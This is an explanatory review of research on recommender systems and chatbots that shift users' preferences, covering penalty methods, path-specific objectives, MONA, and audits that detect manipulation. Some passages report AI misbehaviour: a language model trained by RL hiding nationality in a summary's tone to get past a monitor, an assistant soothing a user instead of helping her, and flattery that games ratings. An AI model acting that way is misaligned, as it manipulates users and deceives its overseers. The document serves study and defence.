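Before releasing a new recommender, a company could try to forecast how it would change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this with records that companies already have. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, lists of numbers describe the user's tastes (u) and an item (x), and the item's value to the user is uᵀx. The company never observes u. It knows only which slates it showed and what people picked from them. The method has three steps:

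1. A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and estimates the user's current tastes. An assumed formula for how people pick from a slate turns this estimate into a probability for each item on the next one. Training adjusts the network until it predicts people's actual choices well.
2. The trained network then stands in for the user while the new recommender supplies the slates. Each simulated choice joins the history, the network updates its estimate of the user's tastes, and the recommender produces another slate.
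3. The researchers compare the resulting tastes with "safe shifts", which are changes they are willing to trust.

Two safe shifts serve as baselines. In the first, users' tastes stay where they started. In the second, the "natural" shift, tastes develop as they would if a recommender showed items at random.

To measure how far a recommender departs from a baseline, Carroll and colleagues take the items that users pick and value them by the baseline tastes. If a recommender has turned a jazz fan into a fan of conspiracy videos, the videos score well by the user's current tastes and badly by the original ones. The penalised reward for each step adds up three valuations:

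uᵀx + ν₁u₀ᵀx + ν₂uₙᵀx

Here u is the user's current tastes, u₀ the initial tastes and uₙ the natural ones. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight.

They tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that are easier to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which gave RL a reason to move people toward those tastes. The table shows average totals per user:

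| Tastes used to value the items | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Ordinary RL earned the most engagement, but the items users ended up picking had no value by their initial tastes. Penalised RL kept users much closer to both baselines. Its engagement was 30% below ordinary RL's and 8% below the myopic policy's, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slightly lower. The totals are weak evidence of benefit to users. They add up the same three terms that the penalised policies were trained to maximise, so a high total mainly shows that the training worked.

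These figures use the simulated users' true tastes, which a real company wouldn't know. When the researchers used the learned network instead, penalised RL still ranked above ordinary RL, but the network overestimated how well ordinary RL did. It estimated a total of 8.91 for the RL policy in the table, whose true total was 6.33, and 7.17 for an RL policy trained on the network's own simulated choices, whose true total was 3.36. Its estimates for the penalised policies were much closer, so it was least accurate for the policies it is meant to detect.

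Even with a perfect forecast, someone has to choose how much weight to give the user's original tastes relative to current clicks. In the clip example with γ = 0.9, always showing clips to a calm user is worth 6.57 clicks, and always showing articles is worth 5.0. By the calm user's original tastes, the clips are worth 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 and the articles 5. If both measures count equally, clips still score higher, 10.57 to 10. The penalty protects the user only if the original tastes count more than about 1.57 times as much as current clicks.

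### Is a random feed a natural baseline?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's users with people who could see all the available content and freely decide what to watch. Nobody can collect such data, so they approximated it with random slates, which at least remove the recommender's own choices.

But a random feed changes people too. Suppose the app tosses a coin to choose between a clip and an article, and hooked users stay hooked. Each visit then hooks 10% of the users who are still calm, so after ten visits about 65% of those who started calm are hooked. Under the natural baseline, all of this change would count as safe.

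Random recommendations can also polarise opinions. Dean and Morgenstern took their rule for how tastes change from earlier theoretical work on opinions. Under that rule, if everyone sees the same randomly chosen items, the population almost surely splits into two opposing camps in the long run. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, random political posts polarised users as well. A random feed also reflects the catalogue, so if most uploads are sensational clips, most of the feed will be too.

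A comparison with random recommendations can show what a company's targeting adds, but not how people would have developed without the service. Using initial tastes as the baseline avoids this problem, but treats every change as suspect, including changes that come from learning.

Dean and Morgenstern instead propose the mix of items described earlier, which keeps tastes approximately where they started. If the initial tastes are known, the total shortfall from perfect stability grows only logarithmically with time. If not, the recommender has to estimate them from people's reactions, and each item it shows for this purpose changes their tastes slightly.

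### Ignoring reward that comes through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive without deciding which tastes are good. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and if deliberate manipulation could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be delicate in this sense.

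One method still rewards clicks, but it calculates each action's reward as if the delicate part of the state had developed as it would under a default action. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts every path that runs from the action through the delicate part to the reward.

In the clip example, suppose the default is an article. A clip then earns 0.4 clicks from a calm user now and nothing extra later, because the calculation assumes the user stays calm. An article earns 0.5, so the app shows articles whatever γ is. Unlike the penalty, this method has no weight that someone could set too low.

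In a toy experiment, a path-specific agent did not deliberately change the delicate state, but it took advantage when that state changed by accident. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10, while the path-specific agent takes the long route. Farquhar and colleagues then made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident, and then it took the short route.

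They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. In a feed, however, it means that if random exploration happens to hook a user, the app will keep showing that user clips. The method also wouldn't fix the earlier myopic app that couldn't detect who was hooked, because that app hooked people even though it already ignored later reward.

#### The news site again

Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based training had sped up the changes in users. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the site, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They changed only the score used to choose which recommenders get copied. The three versions calculated this score as if interests had stayed fixed, as if interests had drifted slightly on their own, and as if users had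 received random recommendations.

All three versions slowed the change in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping also slowed the change at first, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate, which led to more change.

None of the methods stopped the drift, because an accurate recommender on this site strengthens people's existing interests even when it gains nothing by doing so. Random recommendations also caused some drift.

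Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive to change a delicate state makes a system safe only if that state is also "stable", meaning that actions taken for other purposes seldom harm it. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also warn that the content that best fits someone's present views may happen to radicalise them, and a system that optimises only for the next click would still show it.

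The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers need a correct causal diagram and some way to observe the delicate state, which is difficult when that state is a user's beliefs. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure how much of the reward comes through each causal path. A simulator can calculate this, but a company using one would again depend on a model of its users.

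### Short-sighted training with long-sighted approval

Some useful recommendations pay off only later, such as a first jazz album for someone who might come to love jazz. A purely myopic system has no reason to make them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to allow such choices without letting the system discover long-term plans by trial and error. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The system maximises only

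immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the overseer, a person or another model, judges in advance how useful the action will be later. The system gets no credit for what actually follows. A plan to hook calm users, which sacrifices clicks now for more clicks later, therefore earns nothing extra unless the overseer approves of it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA on three artificial tasks, none of which involved a recommender system. In one, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant using only the rewrite. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

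Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. A monitor that checked for references to nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and its decisions stayed about the same when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

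The approval has to be based on a judgement of the action rather than a measurement of its results. In another version, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen model made after reading the summary. The trained model again learned to convey nationality, because this improved the frozen model's decision. Pinterest's downstream rewards have the same problem because they depend on what users do later, so they could reward a choice that works by changing the user.

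MONA also can't prevent a system from exploiting its reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of flattery, since one pleasing reply can earn a high rating. MONA would not have fixed Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, which gave one reply and received one rating. A system trained with MONA can also gain by misleading the overseer about an action's likely effects.

This approach also reduces performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise as good. For 2025 systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead. A large feed makes far too many choices for people to judge, so the approval would have to come from a model, and the recommender might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

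### Asking people whether it was worth it

A company can also add users' judgements of the content to the reward. It might ask a small sample of users whether a video was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and reward the recommender for both clicks and predicted "yes" answers.

Suppose that users in the clip example would say yes to 60% of articles and 30% of clips, and that γ is 0.9. Always showing articles to a calm user then yields 5 clicks and 6 yes answers, both discounted as before. Always showing clips yields 6.57 clicks and 3 yes answers. Articles give the app a higher reward if a yes counts for more than about half as much as a click.

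But this holds only if being hooked doesn't change people's answers. If hooked users say yes to 90% of clips, always showing clips gets about 6.86 yes answers. Clips then beat articles on both measures, so no weighting of the two will protect the user.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Because its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, the assistant learns that calming her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied, so a survey at that point would make the assistant look successful.

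Companies could ask users about their longer-term aims. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes using language models to question users, so as to separate passing curiosity from lasting interests, and then using the answers to rank content. An aim stated before a session can't be a product of that session. But it can go out of date, so when a user's behavior conflicts with it, the system has to determine whether the user has changed their mind or is temporarily acting against it.

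### Penalising harmful content

Another approach keeps the engagement reward and subtracts something for harm. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show that such a penalty can have no effect at all. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful content, but users who reject its suggestions pick something by themselves, and this may be harmful. The platform maximises

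P(click) − λ × P(harm)

where λ is the weight on harm. If tastes never change, a fixed share h of what people pick by themselves is harmful, so P(harm) = h × (1 − P(click)). Substituting this gives

(1 + λh) × P(click) − λh

The best policy is to maximise clicks, whatever the value of λ. A platform that treats its users' tastes as fixed could adopt this penalty in good faith and still make the same recommendations as before.

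The penalty matters once tastes can change. If people's tastes move toward whatever they pick, a popular item may also lead them toward harmful content. Chee and colleagues developed an algorithm that takes this into account and tested it on film data, using the 100 most-rated films and 100 users for each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence. The results for science fiction were:

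| Policy | Chance of a click | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for changing tastes | 81.2% | 3.7% |
| Treats tastes as fixed | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Recommends at random | 38.5% | 12.9% |

Allowing for changes in taste improved both outcomes in this genre and, by smaller margins, in some others. The tastes and films came from real ratings, but the researchers assumed the rule for how tastes change. Random recommendations did the most harm, since users often rejected them and looked elsewhere. This is another reason not to assume a random feed is safe.

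#### Protecting people at risk of suicide

A fixed penalty also treats everyone alike, although the same film may be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a method called RankAid, which adjusts the ranking to the user's state. They are concerned that recommenders may show more and more despairing or self-harm content to people with suicidal thoughts. RankAid scores each item as

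relevance − α × v × ρ + β × v × τ

and replaces negative scores with zero. Here v is the user's vulnerability, ρ is how risky the item is and τ is how likely it is to comfort or calm someone, all from 0 to 1. The weights α and β set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. When v is 0, the ranking doesn't change.

A language model labelled the films in a film-rating dataset from their titles, synopses and tags, classing 18% as harmful and 48% as therapeutic. With α and β at 0.2 and vulnerability at its maximum, the average harmful film loses about 0.12 points and the average therapeutic film gains about 0.10. A therapeutic film can therefore overtake a harmful one whose predicted relevance is up to about 0.22 higher.

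In the simulation, harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations for a user with no vulnerability and 0% for a user with a vulnerability of 0.56. At maximum vulnerability, 97% of the recommendations were therapeutic, up from 53%. A standard measure of how well the ranking fits users' own ratings fell by almost a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call this loss slight and acceptable.

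The result shows that the formula does what its designers intended, but not that it makes anyone safer. The same labels determined the ranking and measured its success, and no people in crisis took part. The simulation also assumed that each user's vulnerability was known. A real service would have to infer it, perhaps from what people search for or write, and a system that maximises engagement could use the same inference to hold a vulnerable person's attention.

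Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite Chee and colleagues' work as showing that fixed penalties can fail or even increase long-term harm. The theorem above supports only the claim that these penalties can fail. It also concerns harmful content that people find outside the platform, so it doesn't show that moving harmful items down a feed would be useless.

### Rewards built around health

Some systems have a measure of health as their reward from the start. Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, simulate one that tells construction workers when to rest or drink water. It keeps track of each worker's health and trust in the system, and the chance that a worker follows a piece of advice equals that worker's level of trust. At each step, the system tries to minimise

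λ × health loss + (1 − λ) × work time lost by following advice

The study compared RL with a planner that looks only two steps ahead. For workers whose trust changes easily, the planner avoided recommending breaks because they would take up work time and bring little immediate benefit. RL recommended them anyway and gradually built up trust, which made its later advice more effective.

A health reward doesn't remove every bad incentive. In this model, trust rises if a worker's health is poor after the system gives advice, because the advice seems justified. It falls if the worker's health is good, because the advice seems unnecessary. The system can therefore gain trust by waiting until a worker is in worse condition, although the health term in the reward discourages this. If whoever sets the weight λ cares mostly about output, the system will give advice only when a worker's health is already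 badly affected.

The model has no separate penalty for the nuisance of being interrupted or for habituation, people's tendency to stop noticing repeated messages, but a designer can add one. Suppose a reminder to walk would add 100 steps today for one user and 20 for another, but each reminder also makes the user ignore later ones, which reduces the user's total by 60 steps over the following week. A myopic bandit that is rewarded for today's steps sends both reminders. If the designer subtracts 60 from the reward for every reminder, the bandit sends one only to the first user.

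The bandit still doesn't plan ahead. As with MONA's approval, the immediate reward includes someone else's forecast of the later effect. The protection depends on how accurate that forecast is, and the penalty for a reminder needs to be larger for people who tire of reminders quickly.

### Whose preferences count?

Each of these rewards prioritises the user's preferences or views at a particular time. A penalty for departing from initial tastes prioritises the user's tastes when they first opened the app, and a survey prioritises their views when they answer it. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper makes this choice explicit with a model in which the reward function can change. At each step the user has a mental state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the value of an event can depend on that state.

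In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want this now, and the first exposure is worth −100 to him. Once he believes, each further exposure is worth +100. The researchers consider several ways to value the outcome:

- If the preferences Bob has at each moment count, the system converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because later gains outweigh the first loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that RL recommenders in effect do this when they add up engagement over time.
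- If only his initial preferences count, the system leaves him alone. But if he already believes when the system learns what he wants, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

All eight of the rules they compare either encourage influence that people may not want or are so cautious that, in many situations, doing nothing is the only optimal choice. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could have. *Constructive Alignment* points out that inaction always passes this test, so a system that followed the rule would often do nothing.

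Mathematics alone can't settle which rule is right. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe a situation in which the influence seems good. For example, someone who hates exercise might come to love it after a few unpleasant weeks, and many people would welcome a push. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it, so an assistant that encourages him serves his present self at the expense of his future self.

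#### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the user should decide which changes are welcome. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care about how their preferences change, and may welcome a taste they acquire by exploring but resent the same taste if someone instilled it without their permission.

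Ashton and Franklin object to both the natural baseline and path-specific objectives because neither depends on whether the user wants their preferences to change. Both could therefore prevent a recommender from helping someone who has asked to develop a taste for opera.

One proposal is for a recommender to warn people how an item might change them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it infers from recent viewing that someone likes 1970s musicals and that person disagrees, it can treat that viewing as an anomaly.

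Such a warning is accurate only if the system can predict how an item will affect a particular person, and the penalty method's main weakness was the difficulty of making that prediction. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their consent. They describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

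#### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far a policy may move people's preferences from a baseline, which restrict influence without forbidding it. The limit on total change adds up the gap from the baseline at every step, so a gap of 0.1 that lasts ten weeks counts as much toward the limit as a gap of 1 that lasts one week.

The formula compares average preferences, so it can miss large changes. Suppose a policy will make a centrist either strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing, with equal probability. The average stays in the centre, so the formula shows no influence. A version that compared the whole range of likely outcomes would detect the change.

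The proposal includes further limits, such as on how much people would later regret what the system did and how far it leaves them with false beliefs. It includes no experiments and doesn't specify how large any of the limits should be. Under the proposal, systems with more influence should have stricter limits, and the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational service, the baseline might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change people.

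A baseline of no intervention works badly for someone who is already on a harmful path, as *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges in the case of addiction. If a user is addicted to watching clips, a strict limit on influence would also restrict attempts to help them stop.

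## How can manipulation be detected?

A company that changes its system's reward still has to check whether the new system manipulates users, and outsiders may want to check too. Both must first decide what counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four aspects of manipulation but doesn't combine them into a single definition, because researchers disagree about which ones are essential.

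| Aspect | Meaning | A possible test in a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the user would raise the system's reward in training | Trace how the reward depends on the user's state |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned how the change would serve its objective | Alter the effect its actions have on users and see whether it adapts |
| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Ask users what they noticed |
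| Harm | The user is worse off than if the system had acted differently | Compare randomised groups on a measure of welfare |

The incentive to manipulate is the easiest thing to check for anyone who knows the system's reward and how far ahead it plans. Companies can also use unit tests like those of Krueger and colleagues. Outsiders seldom know enough to do either. When Twitter published parts of its algorithm, it left out the trained models' weights, which an auditor would have needed most.

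Carroll and colleagues say a system has "intent" if it reliably acts on its incentive, which doesn't require it to have a mind. The test in the table is feasible only in a simulation. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether an app changed them may prompt them to say yes, and even the engineers may not know what their system has learned. An experiment can measure the difference between two groups, but someone still has to judge whether that difference is harmful.

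### Harm without intent

The myopic app described earlier hooked nearly every user it started on clips, without planning to change those users. Clickbait may be a real example of the same effect. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have had to deliberately demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that recommenders had learned to favour them because they brought immediate engagement. Creators' choices about what to post probably contribute too.

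Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to drop intent from the definition of manipulation altogether, since a system that harms someone once during random exploration has done so by accident. That is a reasonable way to decide what to call manipulation, but the user is just as badly off with or without intent, and a test that checks only for planning would not flag the myopic app.

Conversely, a tutoring system is supposed to change what students believe, so evidence of an incentive, or even of intent, doesn't establish harm.

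### Logs and simulated users

Logs are the easiest evidence to get. The weighting method from the first section can score a new policy on old records, but only for users in the state the old policy left them in, so the score leaves out any effect the new policy has on that state. Suppose 10% of the users in the clip app's logs are hooked. The method would then estimate that people click on 44% of clips and 48% of articles. But if the app switched everyone to clips, and each clip hooked a calm user with probability 0.2, about 90% of users would be hooked after ten visits, and people would then click on 76% of clips.

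Long sequences in the logs could, in principle, reveal such a change, but the relevant sequences may be rare. Even if the old policy had chosen between an article and a clip with equal probability at every visit, only one user in 1,024 would have seen ten clips in a row over ten visits.

Researchers can run a policy in a simulator for as long as they like without exposing real people to it. Google's simulator, RecSim, has models of users, items and how users choose between items. It also has a user transition model, which *Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as determining how each interaction affects the user's features. Whether a policy can manipulate simulated users depends on the transition model, because if the designer assumes that tastes never change, every policy will pass a test for preference shifts.

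The 2023 survey *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* calls the user models in RecSim, its successor RecSim NG and several similar toolkits "overly simplistic". More data can improve these models, though Sparr notes that no simulated user will perfectly match the hidden features of real users.

KuaiSim imitates a short-video service more closely. It generates clicks, likes, comments and other responses, and it predicts when a user will end a session and on which day they will return. But *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) found that clicks in KuaiSim varied little from user to user, while likes depended more on individual preferences. A policy that exploits a minority of compulsive clickers would find almost nobody to exploit in such a simulator, so it could look harmless there and still harm users on a real service.

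#### Language models as users

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate users. Each user has a profile, a memory and an opinion, and can post, reply, or follow and unfollow others. The researchers trained the model on real Twitter data. A contextual bandit chooses which posts each user sees.

The simulated users picked the same type of action as the real ones about 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the best model without this training and 36% for random choice. These figures measure whether the simulated users act like people at a given moment. A test for manipulation needs them to change as people do, and the evidence for that is weaker. Huang and colleagues fed in news about US abortion law in the order it happened, and considered the resulting movement in opinion realistic because it followed the course they expected.

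They then rewarded the bandit for getting users with opposing views to interact without toxic replies. The share of such interactions rose from 4% to 56%, and toxicity fell. But the average opinion moved toward support for anti-abortion legislation, from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though the reward had no target for average opinion. This was a simulation, so real users might not shift in the same way, but a live trial of this reward should measure average opinion.

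Huang and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't rely on live experiments alone, because those reveal harm only after people have suffered it. Engineers can also test a policy on simulated users and, if it manipulates them, investigate before releasing it. A good result doesn't prove that the policy is safe, because the simulated users may lack the weakness it would exploit in real people.

### Waiting long enough

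Live experiments avoid the need for a model of people, but most are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most run for two weeks or less. Participants said that changes to a social media ranking affect the number of daily users with a "half-life" of about a month, meaning that half the long-run effect takes a month to appear. If the same fraction of the remaining effect appears each day, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of the total.

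Short tests sometimes even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Facebook removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.

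The workshop's participants mostly agreed that such reversals are rare. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data in 95% of cases. This should reassure a company that wants to forecast activity, but it is less reassuring about manipulation. The results concern business measures, and participants thought reversals were more common in a few cases, including changes to content quality.

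#### Holdout groups

To measure slow effects, many platforms keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't receive the changes everyone else gets. Facebook has kept one since 2013, in which 0.5% of users never see ads. Nine years later, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to measure whether ads made people worse off. They surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, using choices with real stakes to find out how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study could have reliably detected a difference of about $3.18 or more.

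People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, but valued it about as much. Comparing only time spent would have suggested that ads harmed users, which the valuations didn't confirm. Companies could measure the effects of personalisation in the same way, and Twitter kept a group of users without personalised feeds for years.

Such studies need the platform's cooperation, and five of Collis's collaborators have worked at Meta. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) explains why companies may be reluctant. A change that makes people more satisfied after a year can reduce activity in the first weeks, so continuing the experiment looks risky. The institute wants platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. The auditor is needed because a company could neglect the holdout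 group's version, for example by not retraining its models, which would make the main version look better than it is.

Under this proposal, each year's holdout group keeps the design that was in use when the year began. Comparing this group with other users would show whether the year's changes had made people better or worse off, but not which change was responsible. If the feed was already manipulative at the start, it would stay manipulative for both groups. A holdout without personalisation, like Twitter's, would be a better test of the recommender itself.

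### Accounts that pretend to be people

Outsiders can test a feed without the platform's permission by creating accounts, making them behave in a certain way and recording what it shows them. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes two such tests of TikTok in France.

In the first, a researcher manually ran three accounts registered to 13-year-olds, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. Within 20 minutes, almost every video in the three feeds was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. All three accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within three hours.

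The second test was automated to make it easier to repeat. Amnesty's technical partners took the viewing history of one of these accounts and had new accounts replay portions of it, from 150 to 393 videos long, watching each video for the same length of time. They waited half an hour for TikTok to update its model of the user, then collected at least 201 recommendations per account without sending any further signals. Two accounts replayed each portion, and other accounts watched only harmless videos for comparison. Sad videos that the original account had watched made up 4.9% of one portion, and sad videos made up almost 13% of the recommendations that followed. In another portion, the figures were 7.6% and 16%. The effect was weaker for videos about self-harm.

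The 4.9% figure greatly understates how strongly the account signalled interest, because it had rewatched the sad videos and skipped those on unrelated topics. The test also used only 12 automated accounts, as Amnesty International acknowledges, and hundreds of recommendations to the same account aren't independent evidence. But the test is well suited to checking TikTok's claim to EU regulators that it had measures to prevent concentrated content on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness. Amnesty found no sign of these measures in the feeds of accounts registered to children.

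#### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Amnesty's tests had no way to show what a sad teenager would have watched without the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built that comparison into their audit of political videos:

1. They chose the viewing histories of 125 real people, 32 of whom watched mostly centrist news and 93 of whom watched far-right content.
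2. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each.
3. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed simple rules: take the top recommendation beside the video, a random one from the same list, or a random one from the homepage.

Repeating this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 videos, but lasted longer on the homepage.

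This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pulling these viewers further right at the time, after the company's 2019 changes to it. It is weaker evidence that earlier recommendations hadn't shaped their tastes. The real histories came from people who had been using YouTube, perhaps for years, and what they had been shown may have influenced what they later chose. An automated account can't reveal that influence because it has no tastes to change.

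The two audits reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Amnesty measured whether TikTok shows more sad videos to an account that lingers on them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured whether YouTube's recommendations were more partisan than what people chose for themselves. Neither audit measured how the videos affected viewers.

### When few users are harmed

All these methods can miss harm to a small group if they report only averages. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are susceptible to manipulation, and an update makes its replies to them much worse:

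| Users | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (2%) | 1% | 60% |
| Everyone else (98%) | 1% | 1% |
| All users | 1% | 2.2% |

The 2% of users who are susceptible now receive more than half of all harmful replies. But the overall rate of harmful replies rises by only 1.2 percentage points, which a company might dismiss as noise or accept because the update is popular.

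A small test may not include any susceptible users. If they make up 2% of all users, a random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none. A tester would need about 1,750 randomly chosen conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2.2% in the share that go wrong. If the tester sampled only susceptible users, ten conversations per version would be plenty, because about six would go wrong with the new version and probably none with the old one.

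Researchers therefore have to look for subgroups. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this by oversampling heavy viewers of far-right content. Far-right histories made up 1.12% of their data, so a random sample of 125 histories would have included only one or two.

Testers may not know which user trait matters, as with the favourite colours in Williams and colleagues' experiment. They can send a chatbot pairs of conversations that differ in a single detail about the user, and repeat this for many details. But a tester who checks 100 irrelevant details at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms, and so needs to confirm any difference on new conversations.

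Another way to detect manipulation in feeds is to compare the most extreme use in two randomised groups, because a new ranking might leave average use unchanged while doubling the number of people still scrolling at 3 a.m. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends tracking excessive and night-time use this way, together with surveys about regret and lost sleep. It also calls on companies to publish their measures of long-term value separately for the heaviest 1% or 10% of users.

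### Tests for chatbots

Chatbots are easier to examine than feeds because anyone can read their replies, so public benchmarks can check them for manipulative wording with little effort. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for six "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people against their own intentions, including user retention, where a chatbot tries to keep the person coming back. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) has 401 examples in seven categories of harm, each with a safe and an unsafe response. It tested six models and found systematic weaknesses.

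A benchmark can find manipulative wording, but not whether it works on anyone. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, therefore tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason. They compared three conditions:

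- In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- In the second, it had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive.
- In the third, people read cards that also favoured one side, and didn't talk to the model.

The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants rated their views before and after, then could act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional.

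Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model was given only the goal. On policy, both versions changed people's beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did. The two did not differ significantly, even though manipulative replies were more than three times as common in one. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already held. On supplements, the version given only the goal was worse than the cards at strengthening such views.

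Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to measure how much a chatbot influences people. Akbulut and colleagues accept that the belief changes aren't a clean measure of manipulation either, because honest arguments also change minds. The researchers also gave the model its hidden goal, so the experiment tests what the model can do when someone wants it to manipulate, not whether training on user feedback would lead it to manipulate without being given that goal.

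*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses belief change to test whether an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation can counter their effect. It builds on a finding by Shen and colleagues that chatbots with hidden incentives can shift people's beliefs in ordinary conversations about advice, at least in the short term.

Even a study as large as Akbulut and colleagues' has trouble detecting manipulation that works only on a small group. Each condition had about 1,100 people per topic, so a susceptible 2% would be about 22 people, too few to change the average much. Recruiting more of them would expose vulnerable people to a system that might harm them, and Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing real harm in an experiment. Testers can use simulated users instead, as Williams and colleagues did, but these may distort the results. In the artificial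 conversations that Akbulut and colleagues generated to add to the real ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with people.

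## What does the law require of these systems?

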